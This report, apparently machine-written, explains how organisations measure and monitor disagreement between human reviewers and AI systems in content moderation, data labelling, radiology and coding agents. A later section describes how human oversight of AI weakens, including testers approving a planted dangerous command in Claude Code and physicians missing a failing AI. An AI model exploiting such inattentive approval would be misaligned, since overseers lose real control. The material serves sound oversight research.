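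People may disagree about a text because the rule is unclear or because the text is hard, and rewriting the rule helps to tell which. In one of the 14 studies, which covered references to an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues added clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also agreed more with the people. But two of the smaller models did worse under the longer instructions, so an organisation should test a new guideline on the model it uses.

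The increase among the human classifiers may be partly artificial, because they were the three authors, who had written the new rules and had already classified the same texts. The original rules were also the authors' own summaries of published articles, which probably made them easier to improve than a guideline that professional reviewers have used for years.

Some texts stay ambiguous however well the rule is written. Telling reviewers to answer "no" whenever they are unsure would increase agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it can make the measurement less valid. They suggest reporting a range instead. If 30 of 100 texts clearly qualify, 55 clearly don't and 15 are ambiguous, the share that qualifies is between 30 and 45 per cent.

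### Disputes among Reddit moderators

A faulty filter and an unclear rule both produce disputes, but they need different repairs. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.3 million approvals and removals made in 24 Reddit communities before December 2022. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases made up 13.5 per cent of all actions.

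Most disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. Alipour and colleagues looked at the first and last action in each case and put the share at 87 per cent, with about 8 per cent beginning and ending with a person. They also report that 54 per cent of the disputed actions involved only people, which is hard to reconcile with those shares, so the exact split is uncertain.

The bots' mistakes were often crude. One filter removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it searched for "tren" to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Another treated "europoor" as racism when a European had used it as a joke about themselves. Fixing these errors requires repairing the filters, not retraining moderators, and the rules may already be clear.

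Disputes between people seem to need a discussion of the rule more often. Trolling, which depends on what the writer intended, made up almost 10 per cent of disputed cases in which someone had given a reason, but 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Rules about formatting and links caused few disputes.

Alipour and colleagues also had six language models predict the final decision from the comment and the community's rules. The best model scored 0.59 on cases where people had overruled a bot and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed with one another. A coin toss would score about 0.5 at most. Even on undisputed human decisions, the model scored only 0.61, so it would have been a poor way to settle any of these cases.

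The same model scored about 0.51 on bot decisions that nobody had disputed. These may include many wrong removals that no person checked, in which case some of the answers counted as the model's errors were correct. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs, and many of the communities were political or controversial, so the rate of disputes may differ elsewhere on Reddit.

### Reversals under the Digital Services Act

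Successful appeals could show platforms in the European Union which of their rules and tools need attention. The European Commission counts almost 50 million reversals in two years, or 30 per cent of appealed decisions. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies also reviewed more than 1,800 cases from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed. During the same period, 99 per cent of all moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than a law, so platforms can rewrite most of the rules themselves.

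The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many decisions they reverse after complaints, as well as indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. However, the Commission's totals do not separate automated decisions from human ones.

Platforms had to publish their first reports in a common, machine-readable format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). This makes it easier for researchers to compare, for example, how many decisions each platform made about scams or the protection of minors. But a count of reversals doesn't show whether the cause was a bad filter, a careless moderator or an unclear rule. To decide what to correct, a platform would have to sort its own reversals by rule, by whether a person or a tool made the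 decision, and by why the decision was wrong.

### Finding wrong labels

The labels in a model's training or test data are usually earlier human judgments, so when a model disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, they had a model predict the label of every item without training on that item, so that it could not memorise the answer. They used the predictions to estimate how often people had mistaken each category for each of the others, and so how many labels were probably wrong. They then flagged that number of items, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favoured another label.

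Five online workers examined each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where workers examined only a sample. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share ranged from 15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to 90 per cent for a set of sound clips. Automatically replacing every flagged label would have changed about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

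A wrong label can't always be replaced with a correct one. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers rejected 2,916 labels. They agreed on the model's suggestion for 1,428, thought both the original label and the suggestion applied for 597, thought neither applied for 293, and reached no majority for 598. The 597 reflect a fault in the rules, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label even if it shows two things.

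In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four language models, each with four different prompts, whether a piece of text was consistent with its source, and averaged their answers. In 640 examples from four datasets, the combined models disagreed with between 17.5 and 39.4 per cent of the original labels, depending on the dataset. Two experts judged the disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer, and found the original label wrong in slightly under half of them. When the models were more than 95 per cent confident, the original label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time. A team with limited time should therefore check the most confident disagreements first.

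With the corrected labels, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73 to 83 per cent. Part of this rise may be an artefact of discrepant analysis, because Nahum and colleagues had the experts check only the labels that the combined models disputed, and GPT-4 was one of those models. The label errors they found are still real, but the study is better evidence about the datasets than about the models' accuracy.

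An audit of aircraft maintenance records shows why someone should establish the cause before changing a label. In Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, a classifier read technicians' reports on faulty cockpit displays and predicted which parts the workshop had replaced. The labels came from the record of parts issued. GE Aerospace engineers and an academic colleague examined all 168 cases in which the classifier had got the label wrong, out of 1,279:

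| Cause | Cases | Likely correction |
|---|---|---|
| The report and the parts record did not match | 126 | Find out which record is wrong, or why they differ |
| The classifier had misread the report | 35 | Improve the classifier |
| The fault did not fit any of the four categories | 7 | Add or change categories |

In 61 of the 126 mismatches, the technician had reported a faulty part but the record showed no such part issued. Whether the label is wrong in these cases depends on what the company uses it for. A label used to forecast demand for spare parts should record what the workshop used, even if the report differs, but the technician's account may be the better label for studying why displays fail.

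The auditors saw the report, the label and the classifier's prediction together, so the prediction may have swayed them. They also did not examine any cases that the classifier got right. Ihshaish and colleagues acknowledge that the audit therefore cannot show how common such mismatches are overall.

### Training a model on overrides

If an organisation trains its model on a log of overrides and treats every reviewer's answer as correct, the model will learn some of the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose moderators overturn 1,000 removals and are wrong in 100 of them. If the mistakes are scattered across many kinds of post, the 900 correct decisions will mostly outweigh them. But if 100 of the overturned removals involve similar insults against one group, and 80 of those decisions are wrong, the model will learn to leave such insults up.

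Two of the studies of wrong labels show models learning mistakes this way. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were better than smaller ones at reproducing people's systematic mistakes. On mislabelled test items, the larger models matched the wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a small model trained on uncorrected labels ranked second of nine when tested on the original labels, and eighth on the corrected ones.

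Filtering the training data can improve a model. Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed training labels that their combined models confidently rejected, which improved a smaller model's performance by up to 4 per cent. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels did not help. However, the test labels came partly from the same combined models, which may have favoured a small model trained to resemble them. For overrides, a safer filter is to train only on cases that someone other than the original reviewer has settled.

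Even if every override is right, the log contains only mistakes that somebody noticed. In 95 per cent of the Reddit disputes that began with a bot, the bot's first action was a removal. A filter that learned from the reversals would be trained on thousands of examples of removing too much and hardly any of removing too little, so it would probably become more lenient whether or not it should.

A study of Bluesky provides some evidence of what such a log would leave out. Majumdar and colleagues took 1,000 posts that the platform's moderation service had not labelled but that closely resembled posts it had, and judged that 34.6 per cent broke the rules. That rate is higher than for Bluesky as a whole because the researchers had looked for likely violations. In 1,000 random posts, they found 2.7 per cent unsafe, while Bluesky had labelled 0.6 per cent. The researchers annotated the posts themselves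 using public rules, so Bluesky's own staff might have decided some cases differently. But a log of overturned decisions would not include these unlabelled posts, so a developer who wants a model to catch such violations has to add a random sample of cases that nobody flagged.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on which recommendations the model can make. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a risk tool that used to recommend detaining a migrant, releasing them or referring the case to a supervisor. In 2017 the agency removed the option to recommend release. It had already removed the option to recommend bond in 2015, The Intercept (2020) reported. The Department of Homeland Security said it made the 2017 change to follow an executive order, according to a statement quoted by Defense One (2018). Officers had been able to depart from the tool's recommendations, but the government did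 not present the change as a response to that.

After the change, releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. A new model trained on the officers' decisions would learn to recommend detention partly because the old tool had. Decisions that reviewers made without seeing a recommendation would be better training data, and so would later outcomes.

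Training on a single answer per case can also erase legitimate minority views. Suppose 70 of 100 moderators would leave up a joke about disability and 30 would remove it. If the training data contain only the majority's answer, the model will approve such jokes, and nobody inspecting the data later will know that 30 moderators objected. If most of those 30 are disabled, their votes may have been the most informative.

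Training on the last decision in a dispute has a similar effect. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but it could also mean that newer moderators don't like to overrule senior ones. In that case, a model trained on final decisions would learn the senior moderators' opinions along with their expertise.

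Developers can avoid some of this loss by keeping every vote and training the model to predict how moderators would divide. The model can then send a case to people when it predicts a 70 to 30 split and decide alone when it predicts 98 to 2. The platform still has to decide whether to leave the joke up, but it can set out that choice in a published rule that moderators and users can challenge.

After any of these corrections, the organisation should test the result on new cases that were not used to make the correction and whose correct answers were established independently. A fall in disagreements is not enough, because training a model to copy its reviewers reduces disagreements whether or not the reviewers are right. The organisation should also mark which older labels reviewers made under the previous version of a rule. Otherwise the next round of training will teach the model both versions.

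## Detecting change over time

Correcting a rule or retraining a model should change how often reviewers and the model disagree, but the rate can also move when nobody has corrected anything. If it rises from 14 to 16 per cent over a few months, there are four possible causes:

- The model changed. The vendor released a new version, or someone edited a language model's prompt.
- The cases changed. The hospital bought a new scanner, or a new kind of post became popular.
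- The reviewers changed. They became stricter, began to rely more on the model, or left and made way for new staff.
- The rules changed. The platform banned something it used to allow.

The dates and version numbers in the log can narrow down the possible causes of a change, but they can't show which one was responsible if, for example, a hospital updates its software in the same month it replaces a scanner.

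### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed set of cases with settled answers. The reviewers and the model judge these cases again at intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the results that is too large to be chance must come from the reviewers, the model, or the rules they apply.

| What changed | Live disagreement | Model's anchor results | Reviewers' anchor results |
|---|---|---|---|
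| The model | Usually moves | Move | Steady |
| The cases | Usually moves | Steady | Steady |
| The reviewers | Usually moves | Steady | Move |
| The rules | Usually moves | Move if the model applies the new rule | Move if the reviewers apply the new rule |

A rule change is easy to mistake for drift. Suppose a platform bans a type of joke and tells its moderators but forgets to update the model's prompt. The moderators' anchor results will seem to get worse, because the settled answers follow the old rule. Experts therefore need to settle the affected anchor cases again when the rule changes, so that moderators are marked correct for following the new rule and the model is marked wrong for still following the old one.

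If both sets of anchor results are steady, the live cases have probably changed, but the anchor set can't show whether the new mistakes come from the reviewer, the model or both. Images from the old scanner don't test how the software reads images from the new one. To find out, someone has to adjudicate a sample of recent cases, including some on which the reviewer and the model agreed.

Two changes can also cancel out. In the earlier example, independent error rates of 10 per cent for the reviewers and 5 per cent for the model gave a disagreement rate of 14 per cent. If an update cuts the model's error rate to 2 per cent while new recruits raise the reviewers' rate to 12.5 per cent, the disagreement rate is still 14 per cent. On an anchor set of 1,000 cases, however, the model's errors would fall from about 50 to 20, and the reviewers' would rise from about 100 to 125.

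The drop from 50 to 20 is too large to be chance, but the rise from 100 to 125 could be. Anchor sets are generally better at detecting changes in models than in reviewers, because the organisation can rerun a model on the whole set overnight. Most fixed software also gives the same answer to the same image every time, so a single different answer shows that someone has changed the software or its settings. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so the organisation needs several runs to learn how much variation is normal. Reviewers take far longer and may remember a striking case, so it is better to draw their anchor cases from a large pool and mix them into ordinary work.

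### Rescoring old exam answers

Testing organisations have worried for decades about rater drift, a change over time in how strictly or consistently a person applies the same criteria. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes a study in which judges of dramatic performances changed in severity within a month, regardless of their expertise. Another study found differences in severity across seven days of marking. In Park's own simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score categories, while changes in how well raters could tell good work from bad had a larger effect.

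When a test reuses a question, the organisation can check for drift by asking its current raters to rescore answers from the earlier sitting. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in the ETS report *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that comparing the average old and new scores can produce false alarms if the sample contains equal numbers of answers from each score level.

Rescoring equal numbers of past passes and fails can make raters look much stricter than before, even if their standards haven't changed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers deserve a pass, and raters make the wrong decision on 10 per cent of answers. They pass 260 answers, 80 of them by mistake, and fail 740. Years later, equally accurate raters rescore 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails. They pass about 65 of the original passes, because many of those were mistakes, and about 12 of the original fails.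 The number of passes in the sample therefore drops from 100 to about 77. If the sample had kept the original proportions of 26 passes to 74 fails, mistakes in the two directions would have cancelled out and the pass rate would have stayed at 26 per cent.

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution uses second scores from the first sitting. For answers that originally received a particular score, the analyst compares the new scores with those that a second rater gave at the time. In the example, a second rater would also have passed about 65 per cent of the answers that the first rater passed, so a figure of 65 per cent today is no sign of drift. The analyst does this for each original score and combines the results:

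*E* = Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ) / √(Σ *w*ₖ²*s*ₖ²)

For answers originally scored *k*, *x*ₖ and *y*ₖ are the two average rescores, *s*ₖ is the standard error of the difference between them, and *w*ₖ is the share of all original answers with that score. If there has been no drift, *E* should lie between about −2 and 2 in 95 per cent of checks.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested the methods on simulated scores. When the sample had equal numbers of answers from each score level, the usual comparison gave far too many false alarms, whereas this method gave them only about 2 per cent of the time. It detected drift in 79 per cent of the simulations that contained any, though real raters may drift in less orderly ways. Organisations have good reason to keep using unrepresentative samples, because a representative one might include too few answers with a rare score to show what raters are getting wrong. The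 method requires that two people scored at least some of the answers the first time.

If people build an anchor set from a disagreement log and treat a single reviewer's old decisions as the correct answers, some of those answers will be wrong, and a later reviewer who corrects them will seem to have drifted.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

The control charts described for individual reviewers can also track the whole team's disagreement rate from week to week. With a baseline of 14 per cent and 1,000 cases a week, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so control limits set three standard errors from the baseline are 10.7 and 17.3 per cent.

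A week at 16 per cent is only 1.8 standard errors above the baseline, so it looks unremarkable. If the underlying rate rose to 16 per cent and stayed there, about one week in seven would cross the upper limit. A signal would take about seven weeks on average, with a one in ten chance of taking more than 15.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that a control chart would ignore one at a time:

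*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *b* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is this week's disagreement rate, *b* is the baseline and *k* is an allowance for small fluctuations, usually half the change the organisation wants to detect. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. When it passes a chosen limit, someone investigates.

With an allowance of one point, only the part of the rate above 15 per cent adds to the sum. In the next table, the underlying rate has risen to 16 per cent and the limit is 5.5 points.

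| Week | Disagreement rate | Difference from 15 per cent | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 16.8 | +1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 14.7 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 16.5 | +1.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 16.2 | +1.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 16.1 | +1.1 | 6.2 |

No week comes near 17.3 per cent, but the sum passes its limit in week 6, which is about the average wait for a rise of this size. The limit of 5.5 points is cautious because chance alone would almost never reach it. A limit of three points would cut the average wait to less than four weeks, and false alarms would be about as rare as on the control chart, perhaps one in ten years or more.

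The last week in which the sum was zero also gives a rough date for the start of the change, and the auditor can compare this date with the dates of software updates and new rules. To detect a fall in disagreement, the organisation needs a second sum that adds up shortfalls. A fall may be good news, but it can also mean that reviewers have stopped checking the model's answers.

All these waiting times assume that the underlying rate is constant and the observed rate varies only by chance. In practice, a hospital may see more injuries every winter, and bad weeks may come in runs. It is safer to test the limits on a year or two of old records first and count the false alarms they would have given.

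### How Pinterest checks its LLM labels

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A language model labels a sample of the content. The sample over-represents popular and suspicious items, and the calculation corrects for this.

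A small change in the model can look like a large change on the platform. Suppose 0.1 per cent of views are of violating content, and the model flags 90 per cent of those views but also 0.1 per cent of all others. The measured rate is 0.19 per cent, nearly twice the true one. If a new version flags 0.2 per cent of the other views, the measured rate rises by about half, to 0.29 per cent, although users are seeing no more violations.

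Before Pinterest starts publishing a measurement, its model has to perform well enough on a "gold set" labelled by the company's policy experts. Pinterest also compares the model's results with the majority vote of three people. After launch, people label a random subset of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically retests the model on refreshed gold sets. The daily labels cover the content that users are seeing now, but if people and the model begin to disagree, either could have changed, and the experts' labels help show which.

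Refreshing the gold set keeps it relevant, but the results may then change because the new cases are easier or harder. An organisation can avoid this by testing the model on both the old and new sets at each changeover, or by keeping part of the set permanently. Similarly, when Pinterest updates the separate model that chooses its samples, it runs the old and new versions together to confirm that they give consistent estimates. When a policy changes, Pinterest periodically relabels older content so that the figures remain comparable.

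Pinterest alerts a member of staff if the weekly average shifts by more than the smallest change the sample can reliably detect, typically 5 to 6.5 per cent of the average's usual level. Staff then have the model label the same items again, and send the positive items with the most influence on the estimate to experts. They treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have done this. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, sampling error causes less of the short-term movement than labelling quality and changes in topic do. Labelling more items would not help much with either of those.

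The comparison of individual models shows why Pinterest tests every update. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught the smallest share of violations, 14 points below a single human reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught the largest, four points above the reviewer. A company that switched from Claude to Gemini without testing might report a surge in harmful content even if the actual amount had not changed. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures confidential and has not published how often its checks have caught a drifting model, so it is hard to judge how well the checks work.

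### The Assess-AI registry

Most hospitals have no gold set for each detector they use, but they do have radiologists' reports. Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology (ACR), a US professional body, uses these reports to monitor detectors at many hospitals. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* and the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describe the process:

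1. The detector analyses a scan, and a radiologist writes a report on it.
2. The hospital removes identifying details except the date, and sends the registry the detector's result, the report, and information about the patient and the scanner.
3. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull. The ACR calls the answer "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked it.
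4. The registry compares this answer with the detector's result. If they match, the case is concordant.
5. Each month, the hospital can compare its concordance rate with the national rate for the same detector and task.
6. If discordant cases increase, the hospital can match them to its own records and look for the cause.

The national comparison can partly make up for the lack of an anchor set. If concordance falls at one hospital but not elsewhere, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner or a change in how its radiologists write reports. If it falls everywhere at once, the vendor may have updated the detector.

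Hospitals could easily misread the 95 per cent confidence interval that the dashboard displays around the national rate. If the national rate is 95 per cent, based on 100,000 scans, the interval extends less than 0.2 percentage points either side. A hospital with 400 scans and a rate of 94 per cent would be far outside it, although its own margin of error is about two points. The interval shows how precise the national estimate is, but gives little indication of how much hospitals normally differ.

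According to the American College of Radiology's announcement (2026), the registry covers 12 tasks, including detecting blood clots in the lungs and estimating bone age. The college also published a technical paper on the registry in its own journal in 2026. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully taking part and dozens more were preparing to join. The college's announcement gives no error rate for step 3, but studies of the same technique report error rates.

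### Errors in reading the reports

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract radiologists' findings from reports on scans for blood clots in the lungs. The study excluded 24 per cent of the scans because the report was inconclusive or described poor image quality. When experts checked the model's readings of other reports, they found that it had recognised every positive report but misread 8 per cent of the negative ones as positive.

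On the remaining 30,678 scans, a commercial detector found 86.8 per cent of the clots, compared with 94.9 per cent in the tests for its FDA clearance. The language model can't have misread 8 per cent of the negative reports, because more than two-thirds of the 3,279 supposed clots would then be false, and the detector could hardly have flagged 87 per cent of them. But if the language model misread even 1 per cent, about 280 of the supposed clots would be false and the detector's true sensitivity would be about 95 per cent, which would account for the whole gap.

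The detector probably misses some clots, since it found 99.3 per cent of those in the largest, most central position but 72.9 per cent of those in the smallest branches. Mansuri and colleagues also note that the hospitals may not have used the version the FDA cleared. Still, when a finding is rare, a few misread reports can make a detector look much worse than it is.

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, had nine language models read the conclusions of reports on 29,766 head scans. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of these conclusions, mostly ones where the language models' consensus disagreed with a commercial bleeding detector. In 14 per cent, the text was too ambiguous or incomplete to tell whether there was a bleed; for example, it might contain only a statement that nothing had changed since the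 last scan. The language models also often counted scalp bruises as bleeding inside the skull, because the prompt did not explain the difference.

The choice of language model also changed the detector's apparent performance. Flanders and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The same detector output scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted. Concordance could therefore change when a registry replaces its language model, even if the detector, patients, radiologists and rules stay the same. Newer language models probably read reports better, but the registry should run the old and new models on the same reports before switching.

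A larger study found fewer problems. Flanders and colleagues report that *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) checked 200 scans that a detector had flagged and found one missed bleed in the language model's readings and no ambiguous reports. Rohren's team had already developed their prompt on a collection of real reports. They chose the 200 scans at random from all the flagged scans, while Flanders and colleagues focused on disagreements, where unclear reports are likely to collect. A hospital that investigates only its disagreements should expect a similar concentration of unclear reports.

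### What radiologists do in practice

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports on 2024 interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The most common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand, though this was often done only to evaluate software before its launch. One radiologist used language processing to extract findings from reports. Another objected that this leaves "two variables", because the extraction may be wrong as well as the AI being monitored.

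Some hospitals had given radiologists a button to record whether they agreed with the software. Several interviewees said that colleagues didn't use such tools consistently, and one said that people tend to click for errors but not for normal results. If staff stop clicking when they are busy, recorded disagreement will fall in the busiest months for that reason alone.

All 16 interviewees had experience of AI or an interest in it, so radiologists in general may do less monitoring than this group. But the interviews are more than two years old, and more hospitals now use these tools routinely.

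Four of the radiologists suggested adding methods that don't need a correct answer for each case, such as tracking how often the software flags a scan. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods*, a 2026 article, similarly proposes alerts based on changes in a model's inputs and outputs, followed by an investigation of whether the model or its input data is at fault. For example, if the share of scans that a detector flags doubles overnight, the software or the images have probably changed, regardless of what the radiologists wrote.

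Monitoring may become more common. On 1 December 2026 the ACR launched an accreditation programme for radiology departments that use AI, which will assess whether they monitor performance continuously. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. Under the college's practice guidance, approved earlier in the year, departments should also define "stop rules" for their AI tools. A rule that switched off a detector whenever disagreement passed a limit would sometimes remove a good detector, because disagreement can also rise when the radiologists change. A department could instead run the anchor set as soon as disagreement passes the limit, and switch off the detector if its results have worsened or if a quick review of recent cases finds that it is missing bleeds.

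## Why disagreements disappear from the record

An organisation that investigates a rise in disagreement may welcome a fall. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The increase may mean that the agent is proposing fewer bad commands, or that users have stopped reading the requests.

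The approval rate can't distinguish these explanations because it depends on two unknowns, how often the model is wrong and how often the reviewer notices. In the next table, two departments each override 3 per cent of their model's answers, and all the overrides are justified. A seeded error is a wrong answer that the organisation shows the reviewer as if the model had produced it.

| | Department A | Department B |
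|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 4 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Share of errors that reviewers notice | 75 per cent | 20 per cent |
| **Override rate** | **3 per cent** | **3 per cent** |
| Errors that take effect | 1 per cent of cases | 12 per cent of cases |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 40 | About 30 | About 8 |
| Disagreement when reviewers read blind | 4 per cent | 15 per cent |

The last row assumes that reviewers make no mistakes when they read alone. They do, which is one reason to use seeded errors as well as blind readings.

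Dividing the rate of justified overrides by the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch also gives a rough estimate of the model's error rate. In department B this is 3 per cent divided by 0.2, or 15 per cent. With only 40 seeded errors, the true figure could be from about 9 to 29 per cent, which still excludes department A's 4 per cent. The estimate is too high if the seeded errors are harder to spot than real ones, and too low if they are easier.

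The time reviewers take is the easiest evidence to collect, because the log should already contain it, but it is harder to interpret. Arbitrators in the Scottish breast-screening study found three cancers among cases they had decided in 30 seconds or less. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a case open while they do something else. Very short times are therefore a good reason to seed some errors, but they are not enough to conclude that nobody is checking.

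A test of Claude Code suggests that people often approve permission requests without reading them carefully. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, most of them probably weren't reading the commands carefully.

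The formula works only for overrides that correct an error, and Claude Code users also refuse harmless requests, for example because they have changed their minds. Dividing their 3 per cent refusal rate by 13.6 per cent would suggest that 22 per cent of the agent's requests deserve refusal, which isn't credible.

### Automation bias and the heart-sound trial

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to miss something the machine didn't flag, or to follow the machine when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a 1999 simulated flight task, among participants who had accurate instruments and a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. People without the aid did better at monitoring. In both kinds of error, the reviewer and the machine are wrong in the same way, so the log shows no disagreement.

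A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then reduced its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last block of cases, they deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and what they saw.

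The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six of the 48 volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. The experiment used a laboratory task involving one diagnostic skill, and 38 per cent of the participants were still in training. Real systems also seldom fail so abruptly, but this limitation makes the result more worrying, because a gradual failure should be harder to notice.

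A disagreement log would probably have revealed the failure, even though most of the physicians reported nothing wrong. At the start, the AI was right 90 per cent of the time and the physicians 81 per cent, so they can't have disagreed on more than 29 per cent of cases. If the AI was always wrong in the last block, every correct answer from a physician disagreed with it, so the disagreement rate must have been at least 58 per cent, double the earlier maximum. The researchers suggest monitoring by organisations, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. But the log could still have recorded up to 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers in the last block as agreements.

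### What the trial means for blind-first recording

Physicians in one group of the trial had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and people often propose it as a remedy for automation bias. It did not improve performance. In the last block, these physicians were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

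This result is surprising, because a physician's own view should be most useful when the AI is always wrong. The 13-point difference may be partly chance, since each group had only 24 physicians if the groups were equal in size. Even so, the trial gives an organisation no reason to expect that asking reviewers to answer first will protect its decisions.

The procedure is still useful for measurement, because without the physicians' first answers nobody can tell whether the AI misled them or they were never very good at the task. An organisation that wants it only for measurement can use it on a random sample of cases and compare the final decisions with those made in the ordinary way. If the sampled decisions are worse, as they were in the trial, the organisation can reveal the model's answer only after the decision has taken effect, or have a second person read those cases. It also needs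 some cases where reviewers know they won't see a model's answer, to show whether their first answers are worse when they expect help.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who rely on a model may also become worse at the task itself. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had begun using AI during colonoscopies to mark possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres adopted it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier patients (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later ones (145 of 648).

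All 19 doctors were experienced, so poor training is unlikely to explain the fall. But lost skill may not fully explain it either. The patients could have differed between the two periods. The centres were also much busier in the second, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, and doctors miss more when they are tired or hurried. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may only have lost the habit of searching as hard when no software was helping them.

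A reviewer who has become less skilled or less confident will override the model less often, so the disagreement log will show more agreement. The same reviewer's blind readings will contain more mistakes, so disagreement on the blind sample may rise. An auditor who treats those readings as the standard would then blame the model for the reviewer's mistakes. To avoid this, an organisation should collect blind readings before it introduces the model, while it can still measure what its staff can do without help, and then repeat them on an anchor set.

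### Paying people to stay vigilant

Some reviewers stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

Suppose that checking a case takes effort that a reviewer values at 50p, and always reveals any error. The employer pays a fixed sum for each case that ends with the right answer. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, checking raises the chance of payment from 90% to 100%, so the sum has to be more than £5 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in one case in 1,000, the sum has to be more than £500.

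Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer might rationally delay adopting an AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. An AI that was predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others would help, because reviewers would know which tasks to check.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem affects every payment rule based only on how accurate the final answers are, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy. Some of these rules might let pay rise more slowly, but the amount needed still has no upper limit as AI errors approach zero. Their solution is to seed errors and pay a bonus for each one caught. For a reviewer who weighs money against effort, the two schemes compare as follows:

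- Pay for correct answers: *R* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)
- Bonus for seeded errors: *b* × *ρ* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

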